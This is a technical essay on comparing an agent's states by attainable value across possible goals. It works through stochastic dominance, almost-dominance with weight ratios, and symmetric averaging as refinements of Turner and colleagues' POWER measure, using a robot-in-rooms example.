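### Limits on tastes or facts about surroundings

Almost-dominance and fractional dominance require a judgement about which preferences to exclude. For some people, the noise theorem replaces this judgement with a fact about their circumstances. Suppose someone cares only about ending up with more than 50 cents. Without noise, the certain dollar always achieves this and the million-dollar lottery does so 99% of the time. With the 31-cent noise, the dollar achieves it about 95% of the time and the lottery still about 99%, so this person now chooses the lottery.

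For someone with utility −e^(−αx), however, independent noise multiplies both expected utilities by the same number, so it can't change the person's choice while that number is finite. Without noise, this person takes the certain dollar if α is above about 4.6. For exactly those people, noise with tails thick enough to produce dominance makes the expected utility of both options infinitely negative. The theorem covers only utility functions with well-defined expectations, and two infinitely negative expected utilities give no reason to choose the lottery. These people still don't agree with the ranking, so the method excludes some extreme tastes, although the noise determines which.

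Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that thick tails rule out this kind of utility function, but reply that we can replace any utility function with one that has milder tails and agrees with it over as large a range as we like. We could not distinguish the two from observed choices, so the exclusion does not matter for describing past choices. But the replacement can reverse the choice between the lottery and the dollar, purely because of how it values losses far beyond anything observed.

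It is also hard to check whether real background noise has the required properties. Pomatto and colleagues cite evidence that important economic variables are roughly normal near their averages but have thicker tails, the shape their construction uses. However, most data don't include the rare events that would show whether the tails are thick enough. The noise must also be independent of the choice and add to its outcome. That is plausible for money, but nobody can live a negative number of years, so no noise of this kind could make early surgery, with its 4% risk of immediate death, dominate 4.7 years of life for certain. Attainable value also has a minimum and a maximum, so noise in a comparison of states would have to stay within those limits.

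## Comparing the distributions of attainable value

Goal-by-goal dominance requires one state to have at least as much attainable value as another under every goal. One way to relax this is to treat the agent's goal as a random draw from a fixed distribution. Each state then yields a lottery over attainable values, and we can compare these lotteries by FSD or SSD, as we would compare lotteries over money.

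State A has first-order stochastic dominance (FSD) over state B when, for every number v, A's attainable value is at least as likely as B's to exceed v.

Suppose the rewards of the robot's four places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The closet's attainable value is at most v with probability v, and the workshop's with probability v². Since v² is never more than v, the workshop dominates the closet. From the hall, the robot can go straight to the closet or the workshop and stay there, or cross the workshop to the garden. The hall's attainable value is at most v only if the closet's and the workshop's rewards are both at most v, which has probability v². The hall's probability is therefore no higher than the workshop's, so the hall dominates the workshop.

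| State | Probability of v or less | Median | Average (POWER) | Share of goals above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.06v³ (for v up to 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 23% |
| Workshop or garden | v² | 0.71 | 0.67 | 19% |
| Closet | v | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |

FSD therefore ranks all six pairs of places, counting the tie between workshop and garden, while goal-by-goal dominance ranks only two.

POWER compares only the averages, which depend on the scale. Someone might think that raising attainable value from 0.1 to 0.2 matters more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, and average the square roots instead. The closet then scores 0.67 and the workshop 0.80. Someone who cares mostly about goals that the agent can achieve almost fully might average the tenth powers, which gives 0.09 for the closet and 0.17 for the workshop. The integral formula used for money also shows that a state that dominates by FSD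 has at least as high an average under every non-decreasing transformation, as long as the transformation is the same for all goals.

### Pairing each goal with a relabelled copy

The workshop's advantage over the closet doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. If some relabelling of outcomes turns every lottery available from B into one available from A (permuted inclusion), then A first-order stochastically dominates B under every symmetric distribution of goals.

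To prove this, we draw a goal u from the distribution and relabel its utilities in the same way as the outcomes, which gives a goal u′. Each lottery available from B has the same value under u as its relabelled version has under u′, and all the relabelled lotteries are available from A. So A's attainable value under u′ is at least B's under u. Because the distribution is symmetric, u′ has the same distribution as u. Pairing A's value under u′ with B's under u therefore gives a coupling in which A's value is never lower, which establishes FSD.

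For example, if a goal assigns a reward of 0.9 to the closet, 0.3 to the workshop and 0.5 to the garden, the closet's attainable value is 0.9. Swapping the rewards of the closet and the workshop gives an equally likely goal under which the workshop's attainable value is also 0.9.

Turner and colleagues prove the main step as a lemma in an appendix, although they use it for results about POWER and don't mention stochastic dominance. For any increasing function of the best available value, the lemma compares the function's average under one distribution of goals with its average under a relabelled version of that distribution. When the distribution is symmetric, relabelling doesn't change it, and the lemma is a statement of first-order stochastic dominance (FSD).

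The proof works for any relabelling, including one that moves three outcomes in a cycle. Predictions about what a random agent will choose require relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs, but FSD does not, because it does not depend on which state a given goal favours.

FSD can also rank pairs that permuted inclusion leaves unranked, but the ranking may then depend on how utilities are distributed. In the earlier choice between excluding one of three outcomes and boosting one, exclusion dominates if utilities are independent and uniform. Exclusion gives a value above 0.8 for 19% of goals, compared with 10% for boosting, and a value of 0.5 or less for 25%, compared with 26%. Cubing every utility makes the two averages equal. Neither option can then dominate, because FSD never ranks two different distributions with the same average.

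### Which goal gets which value

FSD has a serious flaw as a way to compare states. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and two states with these attainable values:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| State B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sorted from smallest to largest, A's values are 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, and B's are 1, 2 and 3, so A dominates B. Yet an agent with goal 2 or goal 3 does better from B. With a hundred goals arranged in the same way, an agent could do better from B under 99 of them.

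This happens for the same reason that the dominant of the two coin-toss bets could still pay less on a particular toss. With money this hardly matters, because the person choosing doesn't know how the coin will land. But an agent usually knows its goal when it chooses, so only the values it can attain under that goal affect its choice.

The flaw remains even when the distribution over goals is symmetric. Suppose each of three outcomes is equally likely to be the only bad one. The lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its rotated copy (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) then have the same distribution of values, although the original is better for two of the three goals. If an agent with the rotated lottery can also move 0.01 of probability from any outcome to any other, each of its attainable values rises by 0.01. Its position then dominates the original by FSD, but the original is still better for the same two goals.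 A ranking by FSD is therefore not even weakly convergent in Tarsney's sense.

POWER has the same problem, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. As γ approaches 1, one of two neighbouring states has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but going to the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn goals and is a detour for the rest. The gains for that third are large enough to raise the average, and replacing the average with a stricter comparison of distributions doesn't show how many goals do worse.

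If the goals belong to different people, ignoring who gets which value can hide losses. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* by requiring dominance separately for each user. Each user ranks a program's outputs, and a new policy must do at least as well as the old one under every reward function that fits that user's ranking. They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a plane, with two users who both liked short routes but disagreed about whether to avoid certain regions.

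| Training method | Change for user 1 | Change for user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of both users' rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 |
| Pairwise comparisons by both users | +1.80 | −0.22 |
| Separate dominance for each user | +0.62 | +0.44 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of the original policy's reward. The method based on pairwise comparisons had the largest average gain, but only separate dominance made both users better off. The same requirement applied to an agent's possible goals would be goal-by-goal dominance, which leaves pairs of states unranked.

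### Concern for badly served goals

SSD ranks one state above another when the average of every non-decreasing concave transformation of attainable value is at least as high in the first state. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* states an equivalent test for lotteries in general. Applied to goals, the test compares the average attainable value over each state's own worst-served tenth of goals, or any other fraction. The dominant state's average must be at least as high for every fraction.

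Second-order stochastic dominance (SSD) can rank states even when the agent has no control in them. Suppose one state leads to a certain outcome, and another to a coin flip between that outcome and a second one. Under a symmetric distribution over goals, a goal that gives the two outcomes utilities x and y is as likely as one that gives them y and x. The certain outcome is worth x under one of these goals and y under the other, while the coin flip is worth (x + y)/2 under both. The certain outcome's value is thus the coin flip's value plus noise that averages zero, so the coin flip dominates by SSD. If the utilities are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the average value over the tenth of goals for which each state is worth least is about 0.15 for the coin flip and 0.05 for the certain outcome.

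The same argument shows that an even lottery over all outcomes dominates every other single lottery. POWER assigns all of these lotteries the same value, which is right if power means being able to influence the outcome. SSD ranks the even lottery above the others only because chance spreads its results more evenly over the possible goals.

This also means that SSD may not rank a real gain in control as an improvement. Suppose that instead of starting in the workshop, the robot is sent to one of the three rooms at random and must stay there. The workshop has a POWER of 2/3 and the random assignment 1/2, and the workshop is better for five goals in six. But neither FSD nor SSD ranks the pair, because the workshop is also more likely to yield a very low value. The workshop and the garden both have rewards below 0.1 with a probability of 1%, while the average of all three rooms is below 0.1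 with a probability of only 0.45%.

Almost-FSD, applied to the two distributions, ranks the workshop higher at any tolerance above about 0.0054. So relaxing dominance helps when a small difference at one end of the distributions prevents a ranking. It can't help with the three-goal example, where the distributions don't violate dominance.

Attainable value is already an expected utility, so it takes account of the agent's attitude to risk under each goal. A concave transformation of it gives more weight to goals for which the state's attainable value is low, rather than representing caution as it does for money. An agent that knows its goal has no reason to give those goals more weight, so SSD between states isn't suitable for predicting behaviour.

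Risk aversion makes more sense for someone who must choose a state on another's behalf. Someone setting up a workspace for a colleague, without knowing what the colleague will work on, may want to ensure that no project goes very badly. The case for risk aversion is stronger still when the goals belong to different people who will all have to live with the result. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) treats these cases differently in designing an objective for an AI system. It requires a strictly concave function across people, so that the system doesn't concentrate power among a few of them. For uncertainty about one person's goals, it takes a plain average over uniform draws.

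Later work on the same kind of objective even uses a convex function across one person's goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives from axioms that we should raise the probability with which a person can attain each goal to a power ζ greater than 1 before adding up the results. One of the axioms, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) summarises them, is a preference for reliable over uncertain attainment. Suppose that in one state a person can attain the first of two goals with certainty and the second never, and in another they can attain each with 50% probability. With ζ at 2, the first state scores 1 and the second 0.5, but SSD ranks the second higher.

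Both positions seem reasonable. A person can make plans around a goal that is sure to succeed, but may also dislike having a goal that is sure to fail. An advantage of FSD is that we don't need to choose between them, because it ranks only pairs on which the concave and convex transformations agree.

SSD never ranks a state above one with higher POWER, but a criterion that gives more weight to badly served goals can. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* gives an example with two lotteries. The first gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second gives 4 with probability 0.9 and 4.1 with probability 0.1. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.01, but third-order inverse dominance ranks the second higher because it puts more weight on the lowest values than SSD does. If the lotteries are two states' distributions of attainable value and we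 draw two goals at random, the worse served goal gets 2.5 on average from the first state and about 4 from the second.

### No common scale for different goals

Comparing attainable values across goals assumes that a value of 0.6 means the same under each goal. Utility functions don't guarantee this, because multiplying all of a goal's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agent's choices.

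In the three-goal example, multiplying goal 1's utilities by 0.1 and adding 2 changes state A's values to 2.31, 1.1 and 2.1, and B's to 2.1, 2 and 3. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's values are 1.1, 2.1 and 2.31, and B's are 2, 2.1 and 3. So B now dominates A, although the order of the two states under each goal has not changed.

FSD is more sensitive than POWER to how each goal's utilities are shifted and scaled. Adding a constant to one goal's utilities raises the average of both states equally, so the difference in POWER stays the same, and multiplying them by a positive constant only changes that goal's weight in the average. But FSD compares the level reached under one goal with the level reached under another, so even an added constant can change the ranking.

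We might require a ranking by FSD to hold whatever scale we use for each goal's utilities. With finitely many goals, this requirement reduces to goal-by-goal dominance. Suppose B is better than A under one goal. We can add a constant to the utilities of every other goal, large enough that both states' values under those goals are above their values under this one. Now consider a level between A's and B's values under this goal. B exceeds that level under every goal and A under all but one, so A doesn't dominate B.

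The usual remedy is to fix a scale by convention, for example by giving each goal's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome 1. The result about permuted inclusion still holds, because the rescaling treats all outcomes alike and so keeps the distribution symmetric. Other rankings may change. If the original utilities were independent and uniform, exclusion's value after rescaling ranges from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 0.75, and boosting's ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, with an average of 0.7. Exclusion dominated boosting by FSD before the rescaling, but neither FSD nor SSD ranks the two afterwards, because exclusion has the lower worst value and the higher average.

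### Adding background value

An agent may also care about things that don't depend on its state. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers agents who care about the total value in the world and are uncertain how much there is apart from what they do. If this background value is independent of the choice and its results, and adds to the value of those results, it acts like the background noise in the theorem of Pomatto and colleagues.

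By the theorem, for any finite list of states with different POWER, there is some background value that would make FSD rank them in order of POWER. A modest amount can be enough. For example, adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 0.27, on a scale where attainable value runs from 0 to 1, makes the workshop dominate the random assignment to three rooms.

Pomatto and colleagues also show that the average, which for states is POWER, is the only score for lotteries with finite moments that meets three conditions. The score must respect FSD, the score of a sum of independent lotteries must equal the sum of their scores, and a sure payoff of 1 must score 1. The main step of the proof adds to both lotteries the independent noise that makes the one with the higher average dominate. Since scores add up, the noise's score cancels, so the lottery with the higher average must score at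 least as high without the noise too.

They show that if a score must instead never rise when a lottery becomes more spread out around the same average, and must equal the amount when the amount is certain, its only additive form is the average minus k times the variance, where k is zero or positive. With k above 2, this score would rank a state worth 0 under every goal above a state worth 0 or 1 with equal chances, even though the second state dominates by FSD. So expressing concern for badly served goals in this way conflicts with FSD.

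With a fixed amount of noise, FSD still doesn't always match POWER's ranking. Tarsney finds that it takes more background uncertainty to make an option dominant when its higher average depends on a small chance of an extreme payoff. Suppose state B is worth 1 under every goal, while state A is worth 0 under half of all goals and 4 under the others, for an average of 2. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3 is enough to make A dominate B. If A is instead worth 0 under 99.9% of goals and 2,000 under the rest, its average is still 2, but dominance now requires a standard deviation of about 1,800. An observer who accepts only modest background uncertainty could therefore avoid calling a state powerful merely because it is enormously valuable under a few rare goals.

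However, most agents probably have no suitable background value. If total value is bounded above and below, the noise must be bounded too. Bounded noise could never, for example, make exclusion dominate boosting on the scale from 0 to 1, because exclusion's worst value is lower.

Independence is even harder to justify here than in a choice between lotteries. Tarsney's agent has one standard of value and is unsure about the world, but in a comparison of states the goal itself is drawn at random. The same distant events have different values under a goal that favours gardens and one that favours closets, so the background value depends on the goal and the theorem no longer applies.

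## Almost-dominance across goals

FSD between states ignores which goal gets which value, so one state can dominate another and still be worse under most goals. Goal-by-goal dominance compares the states under each goal separately, but tiny losses under a few goals are enough to rule it out. We can relax goal-by-goal dominance as Leshno and Levy relaxed FSD for lotteries, by allowing losses that make up a small enough share of the total difference in value between the states.

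Suppose we want to rank state s above state t. For each goal R, let Δ(R) be the attainable value of s minus the attainable value of t. We draw goals from a reference distribution and take two averages. P is the average gain from being in s, counting zero for goals that favour t. N is the average loss, counting zero for goals that favour s. The violation ratio is

ε* = N/(N + P),

and s almost-dominates t at tolerance ε if N ≤ ε(N + P).

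In the example with three equally likely goals, state A's values were 3.1, 1.1 and 2.1, and B's were 1, 2 and 3. The differences are 2.1, −0.9 and −0.9, so P is 0.7, N is 0.6 and the violation ratio is 0.46. FSD ranks A above B with no violation, but when the values are compared goal by goal, A ranks higher only at a tolerance close to 1/2.

### Which weightings of the goals agree

The tolerance limits how unevenly an observer may weight the goals, just as for money it limits how unevenly a person may value extra dollars. A weighting w assigns each goal a positive number, which multiplies the goal's probability in the reference distribution. Dividing by the average weight makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The weight ratio is the highest weight divided by the lowest.

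The theorem for lotteries has a counterpart for states. The condition N ≤ ε(N + P) holds exactly when state s has at least as high a weighted average of attainable value as state t under every weighting whose weight ratio is at most 1/ε − 1.

The proof follows Leshno and Levy's. Let m be the lowest weight and M the highest. The goals that favour s contribute at least mP to the weighted average of Δ, and the goals that favour t take away at most MN. Therefore

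E[wΔ] ≥ mP − MN ≥ m[P − (1/ε − 1)N].

If N ≤ ε(N + P), then (1/ε − 1)N ≤ P, so the bracket is not negative and s does at least as well.

For the other direction, suppose N is greater than ε(N + P). Give every goal that favours t a weight of 1/ε − 1, and every other goal a weight of 1. This weighting is within the limit, and

E[wΔ] = P − (1/ε − 1)N < 0,

so t does better. For money, the corresponding utility function had corners that needed rounding off. That step is unnecessary here, because nothing requires similar goals to have similar weights.

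The ranking therefore holds up to a weight ratio of exactly P/N, which is 7/6 in the three-goal example. An observer who thinks goals 2 and 3 are each 20% more likely than goal 1 will rank B higher.

In finance, P/N is called the gain-loss ratio. Bernardo and Ledoit proposed it for judging investments, and Biagini and Pınar (2012) study it in *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure*. When the best gain-loss ratio in a market is finite, it equals the smallest weight ratio among the reweightings of the probabilities that make every trade break even on average. For two states, P/N is therefore the smallest weight ratio that can eliminate the lead of s.

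We can also ask how much of the lead survives. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the lowest average of a random quantity, over all weightings up to a given weight ratio, is a statistic called an expectile. Applied to Δ, it is the number v for which

E[(Δ − v)⁺] = (1/ε − 1) E[(v − Δ)⁺],

where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. State s almost-dominates t exactly when v is at least 0, and v is then the lead that s keeps under the least favourable weighting. That weighting puts the extra weight on the goals for which Δ falls below v.

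### From every goal to the average

At a tolerance of 1/2, the weight ratio must be 1, so the only permitted weighting is the reference distribution itself. The condition becomes N ≤ P, which means the average of Δ is not negative, so it ranks states by POWER.

As the tolerance approaches 0, the permitted weight ratio grows without bound, so s ranks above t at every positive tolerance only if N is 0. Attainable value changes continuously with the rewards, so if s is worse than t under one goal, it is also worse under all goals close enough to that one. N is then positive if the reference distribution gives every region of goals some probability, as Tarsney's regularity condition requires. Under that condition, N is 0 only if s is at least as good as t under every goal, which is goal-by-goal dominance.

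The result at this end is weaker if the reference distribution gives some goals zero probability, because no weighting can make those probabilities positive.

Between the two ends, two states with different POWER become ranked when the tolerance reaches the violation ratio of the state with the higher POWER. Lowering the tolerance can only remove rankings.

With any tolerance above 0, almost-dominance can misrank states for an agent whose goal we already know. Knowing the goal means putting all the weight on it, so the ratio of its weight to any other goal's is infinite. If the robot wants only the closet, the closet is better for it, whatever the violation ratio. Almost-dominance ranks states for observers who are uncertain about the goal, but not for those who are very confident that the goal is one of the exceptions.

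### Why the ranking is transitive

At a fixed tolerance, one set of weightings decides every comparison, so almost-dominance is a partial order for the same reason as almost-FSD.

Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, give a more direct proof for lotteries, and it becomes shorter when the goals are already matched. Let D be the lead in POWER, P − N. The condition N ≤ ε(N + P) is the same as

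(1 − 2ε)N ≤ εD.

If s ranks above t, and t above a third state r, then s ranks above r. The lead in POWER of s over r is the sum of the other two leads. Under any one goal, the loss from having s instead of r is at most the loss from having s instead of t plus the loss from having t instead of r, so the N for s against r is at most the sum of the other two. Adding the two conditions therefore gives the condition for s against r.

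The proof depends on measuring losses in proportion to their size. Müller and Wiesel point out that some statistical work uses squared differences, and that a fixed cut-off on the resulting ratio need not be transitive. This also happens with matched goals. Suppose three goals are equally likely and three states have these attainable values:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 3 | 3 | 0 |
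| State t | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| State r | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The differences between s and t are 3, −1 and −1, so the squared losses are 2 out of a total of 11, or 18%. The figure is the same for t against r. The differences between s and r are 2, 2 and −2, so the squared losses are 4 out of 12, or 33%. With a cut-off of 20%, s ranks above t and t above r, but s does not rank above r. Without squaring, the three violation ratios are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.33, so any cut-off that ranks s above t and t above r also ranks s above r.

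Counting goals is worse still. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will choose cares about how many goals favour s, not by how much. The theorem covers this too if we replace Δ by 1 for goals that favour s and by −1 for goals that favour t. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose s under every weighting up to a weight ratio of

Pr(Δ > 0)/Pr(Δ < 0).

But unlike the differences themselves, these signs don't add up across comparisons, so ranking states by majority can produce a cycle. If three states have values (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) under three equally likely goals, the first beats the second under two goals, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. All three have the same POWER, and almost-dominance leaves them unranked at every tolerance below 1/2. A ranking based on the size of the differences avoids such cycles, but it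 can disagree with what most agents would choose.

### Rescaling a goal

The units of a goal's utility are arbitrary, so a ranking of states shouldn't depend too heavily on them. Adding a constant to one goal's utilities raises the attainable value of both states equally, so Δ stays the same. This improves on FSD between states, where adding a constant can make a ranked pair unranked.

Multiplying all of one goal's utilities by a positive number c multiplies Δ by c under that goal. This has the same effect on E[wΔ] as giving the goal c times as much weight. Doubling a goal's utilities therefore has the same effect on any comparison of POWER as making the goal twice as likely.

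Decision theorists met the same ambiguity when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) summarises Karni's 1993 result that if utility has a different scale in different circumstances, we can absorb each scale into the probability of that circumstance without changing any preference. The same choices may fit equal probabilities if we assume the dollar has a constant value, and unequal probabilities if we assume the yen does. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) works out the scales once a person's actual beliefs are known. The scale in each circumstance is the probability we would infer by assuming a constant scale, divided by the actual probability.

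When almost-dominance is used to compare power, the circumstances are the agent's possible goals. The weight ratio therefore has to allow for errors in both the goals' probabilities and their scales, and the two errors multiply. If an observer's probabilities may be off by a factor of 1.5 between goals, and the scales by a factor of 2, only rankings that hold for every weight ratio up to 3 are safe.

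Rescaling each goal's utilities to run from 0 to 1 divides Δ by the range of that goal's utilities. These ranges can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the weight ratio of this change is infinite, and the theorem does not guarantee that rankings will stay the same.

With independent uniform utilities, however, the violation ratio doesn't change. Given the lowest and highest utilities, the others are still uniform between them, so each Δ is the range times a number independent of the range. The average range then multiplies both N and P, and it cancels in the ratio.

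### One room against several

In the closet, the robot has only one room available. Suppose another state lets it choose among k separate rooms, and all the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let X be the closet's reward and Y the highest reward among the k rooms, so Δ = Y − X.

To find the average loss, consider a level v between 0 and 1. The closet's reward is above v and all the others are at most v with probability (1 − v)v^k. Adding this up over all levels gives

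N = ∫ (1 − v)v^k dv = 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

For the average gain, the closet's reward must be at most v and the best of the others above it, which has probability v(1 − v^k):

P = ∫ v(1 − v^k) dv = 1/2 − 1/(k + 2) = k/(2(k + 2)).

The ranking therefore survives weight ratios up to P/N = k(k + 1)/2.

| Rooms to choose from | Share of goals that favour the closet | N | P | Violation ratio | Highest weight ratio |
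|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/20 | 3/10 | 1/7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/132 | 5/12 | 1/56 | 55 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/10,302 | 25/51 | 1/5,051 | 5,050 |

The weight ratio grows with the square of k for two reasons. For every goal that favours the closet, k goals favour the other state. And when the closet is the best room, it usually beats the runner-up only slightly. When k is 10, the average loss among goals that favour the closet is 1/12, while the average gain among the other goals is about 0.46.

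A weight ratio of 55 allows a very different view of the agent. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* covers sets of probability distributions of this kind, which statisticians call density ratio classes, and the 2025 paper includes a formula for how far they can move the probability of an event. If a set of goals has probability p in the reference distribution, a weight ratio of λ can raise it to at most

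λp/(λp + 1 − p).

With ten rooms, the share of goals that favour the closet can rise from 9% to 85%, and the state with ten rooms will still have at least as much POWER. But most agents would then go to the closet. A random agent is guaranteed to be at least as likely to choose the ten rooms as the closet only if the weight ratio is no more than 10.

With two rooms, the workshop and the garden, the limit on the weight ratio is 3. Two earlier changes to the distribution reversed this ranking, and both have an infinite weight ratio. One put more than a seventh of the probability on the goal that rewards only the closet, a goal with probability zero under the uniform distribution. The other gave the closet's reward the cumulative distribution function v³, so the weight, 3v², falls to 0 as v does. A blend of the cubic and uniform distributions reverses the ranking only if it is more than two-thirds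 cubic, which means a weight ratio above 7. The limit of 3 holds for every weighting, so the true limit for a particular family of distributions may be higher.

This guarantee and the one from Turner's thesis each cover cases that the other does not. Under Turner's, the workshop keeps its lead as long as less than 1/12 of the probability moves. At a weight ratio of 3, the least favourable weighting moves 4/15 of the probability, more than three times that limit. Moving 1% of the probability onto a single goal is within Turner's limit but pushes the weight ratio above any limit we could set.

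A high weight ratio doesn't measure the size of the lead. Suppose the robot gets to choose among the ten rooms only once in a thousand tries, and otherwise ends up in the closet. Every Δ is then a thousandth of what it was, and the lead in POWER over the closet falls from 0.41 to 0.0004, but the weight ratio is still 55. Biagini and Pınar criticise the gain-loss ratio in finance partly for this insensitivity to scale. The expectile of Δ does depend on scale. For two rooms against one, it gives a lead of about 0.06, down from 1/6, if some goals may have twice the weight of others.

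A high weight ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the attainable values. Müller and Wiesel bound the effect of such errors for lotteries, and their argument applies here too. If the values in one state are off by e on average, N/P rises by at most e/P. With ten rooms, an average error of 0.01 could lower the weight ratio from 55 to about 24, because N is only 0.0076. Errors of this size are plausible, since POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy.

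### Pairs that a small loss had blocked

The hall and workshop were unranked because the robot can reach the closet only from the hall but can reach the garden sooner from the workshop. When the closet is the best room, the hall is better, and P is 1/12. When the garden is best, the robot in the hall loses at most a tenth of the difference between the garden's reward and the workshop's, because γ is 0.9 and it must first spend one step in the workshop. N is about 0.012, so the violation ratio is 0.13 and the hall ranks higher for weight ratios up to 6.9. With γ at 0.99, the delay matters less and this limit rises to 67.

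Almost-dominance ranks all six pairs of the robot's places at a tolerance of 1/4, counting the tie between the workshop and the garden. At a tolerance of 0.2, it ranks four, leaving out the closet-workshop and closet-garden pairs. Goal-by-goal dominance ranks two of the six.

The agent with a hundred outcomes is an even clearer case. Its position didn't dominate the one that offered only the hundredth outcome. But with independent uniform utilities, only one goal in a hundred favours the narrower position, and by at most 0.01, so N is at most 0.0001, while P is about 0.49. The agent's position therefore ranks higher for weight ratios up to at least 4,900.

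### Excluding one outcome or boosting one

In these examples, the dispute is mostly about which outcomes the agent wants. Tarsney's choice between excluding one of three outcomes and boosting one is different, because it depends on how good the middle outcome is. With utilities of 0, m and 1, exclusion's value minus boosting's is

Δ = (1 + m)/2 − (3 + m)/5 = (3m − 1)/10.

If m is uniform between 0 and 1, Δ rises in a straight line from −0.1 to 0.2 and crosses zero at 1/3, so N and P are the areas of two triangles:

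N = ½ × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/60, and P = ½ × 2/3 × 1/5 = 1/15.

The violation ratio is 1/5, and exclusion ranks above boosting for weight ratios up to 4. The same holds when the three utilities are independent and uniform, because the range cancels. By contrast, FSD between states ranked exclusion above boosting only before each goal was rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Tarsney proved that no complete ranking can predict, for every symmetric distribution of goals, which of these two options a random agent is at least as likely to choose. Almost-dominance doesn't contradict this, because the proof uses distributions under which m is almost certain to be very close to 0, or almost certain to be very close to 1, and their weight ratio relative to a uniform m has no upper limit.

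Even when the weight ratio is within the limit of 4, the ranking by POWER doesn't always match what most agents choose. If goals with m below 1/3 get three times the weight of the others, 60% of agents choose boosting. Exclusion still has the higher POWER, because it can be better by as much as 0.2, while boosting can be better by at most 0.1. To guarantee that at least half of agents choose exclusion, the weight ratio can be at most 2.

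### Adding symmetry

An observer who has no idea which outcomes the agent wants may require a symmetric weighting, in which a goal gets the same weight as every relabelled version of it. This leaves fewer weightings that could overturn a ranking.

To use this, we start from a symmetric reference distribution and average Δ over all relabellings of each goal to get Δ̄(R). Suppose a goal gives the closet, workshop and garden rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The workshop's attainable value is then 0.4 below the closet's. Across all the ways to assign these three rewards to the rooms, the workshop is worse by 0.4 when the closet gets 0.9, better by 0.4 when the closet gets 0.5, and better by 0.6 when the closet gets 0.3. These cases are equally common, so Δ̄ is 0.2.

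Under a symmetric weighting, Δ and Δ̄ have the same weighted average, since all relabelled versions of a goal have equal weight. We can therefore repeat the proof with Δ̄ in place of Δ. The least favourable weighting depends only on the sign of Δ̄, so it is symmetric. State s therefore has at least as much POWER as t under every symmetric weighting whose weight ratio is at most 1/ε − 1 if and only if the violation ratio of Δ̄ is at most ε.

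Averaging never raises the violation ratio of the state with the higher POWER. It lets gains cancel losses within each group of relabelled goals, so N can only fall. The lead D = P − N stays the same. The violation ratio is N/(2N + D), which falls when N does, as long as D is positive. (For the state with the lower POWER, D is negative and the ratio rises instead.)

In the choice between one room and k, averaging removes the violation completely. The closet gets each of the k + 1 rewards equally often, so its average is their mean. The other state gets the highest reward k times out of k + 1, and the second-highest when the closet has the highest. The difference is

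Δ̄ = [(k − 1) × highest − sum of the k − 1 lowest]/(k + 1),

which is never negative. With two rooms, it is a third of the gap between the highest and the lowest reward.

The same thing happens whenever permuted inclusion holds, even if the relabellings don't swap outcomes in pairs. The value of t under any goal is then at most the value of s under a relabelled version of that goal, so s's average value over all relabellings is at least as high as t's.

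Averaging can also rank pairs that permuted inclusion cannot. The table compares some options with three outcomes and independent uniform utilities. "Choice of two" means that the agent can choose either of two fixed outcomes and get it for certain, as it can from the workshop.

| Higher | Lower | Violation ratio | Highest weight ratio | Violation ratio after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two | The third outcome | 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
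| Choice of two | Random assignment to one of the three | 1/14 | 13 | 0 |
| Choice of two | Excluding any one | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
| Choice of two | Boosting any one | 0.26 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Excluding any one | Boosting any one | 1/5 | 4 | 1/5 |

Permuted inclusion ranks only the first pair. In the second, third and fourth, the weaker option includes lotteries that give all three outcomes some probability, or that give any two of them equal chances. No relabelling fits all of these lotteries into a choice between two fixed outcomes, yet that choice has at least as much POWER under every symmetric distribution. The second pair is also the one we could not rank by FSD or SSD when we compared only the distributions of attainable value.

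In the last pair, the agent can exclude or boost any outcome, so Δ is the same for every relabelled version of a goal and averaging changes nothing. Symmetry removes disagreements about which outcomes the agent wants, but not about how easy the agent is to please. An observer still needs a tolerance of at least 1/5 to rank exclusion above boosting.

Turner and colleagues also relabel goals, but they count how many permuted distributions give each state more POWER, whereas averaging accounts for the size of the difference. Averaging therefore shares a weakness of POWER. After averaging, the lottery (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) with the power to move 0.01 of probability between outcomes ranks above (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) with no violation, but under some symmetric distributions about two agents in three prefer the second lottery.

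Averaging is also appropriate only for observers who regard the outcomes as interchangeable. Someone who suspects the robot was built to tidy closets has a reason to give closet goals more weight than their relabelled versions. For them, the violation ratio of the workshop against the closet is still 1/4, and the ranking holds only if they give closet goals no more than three times the weight of the others.

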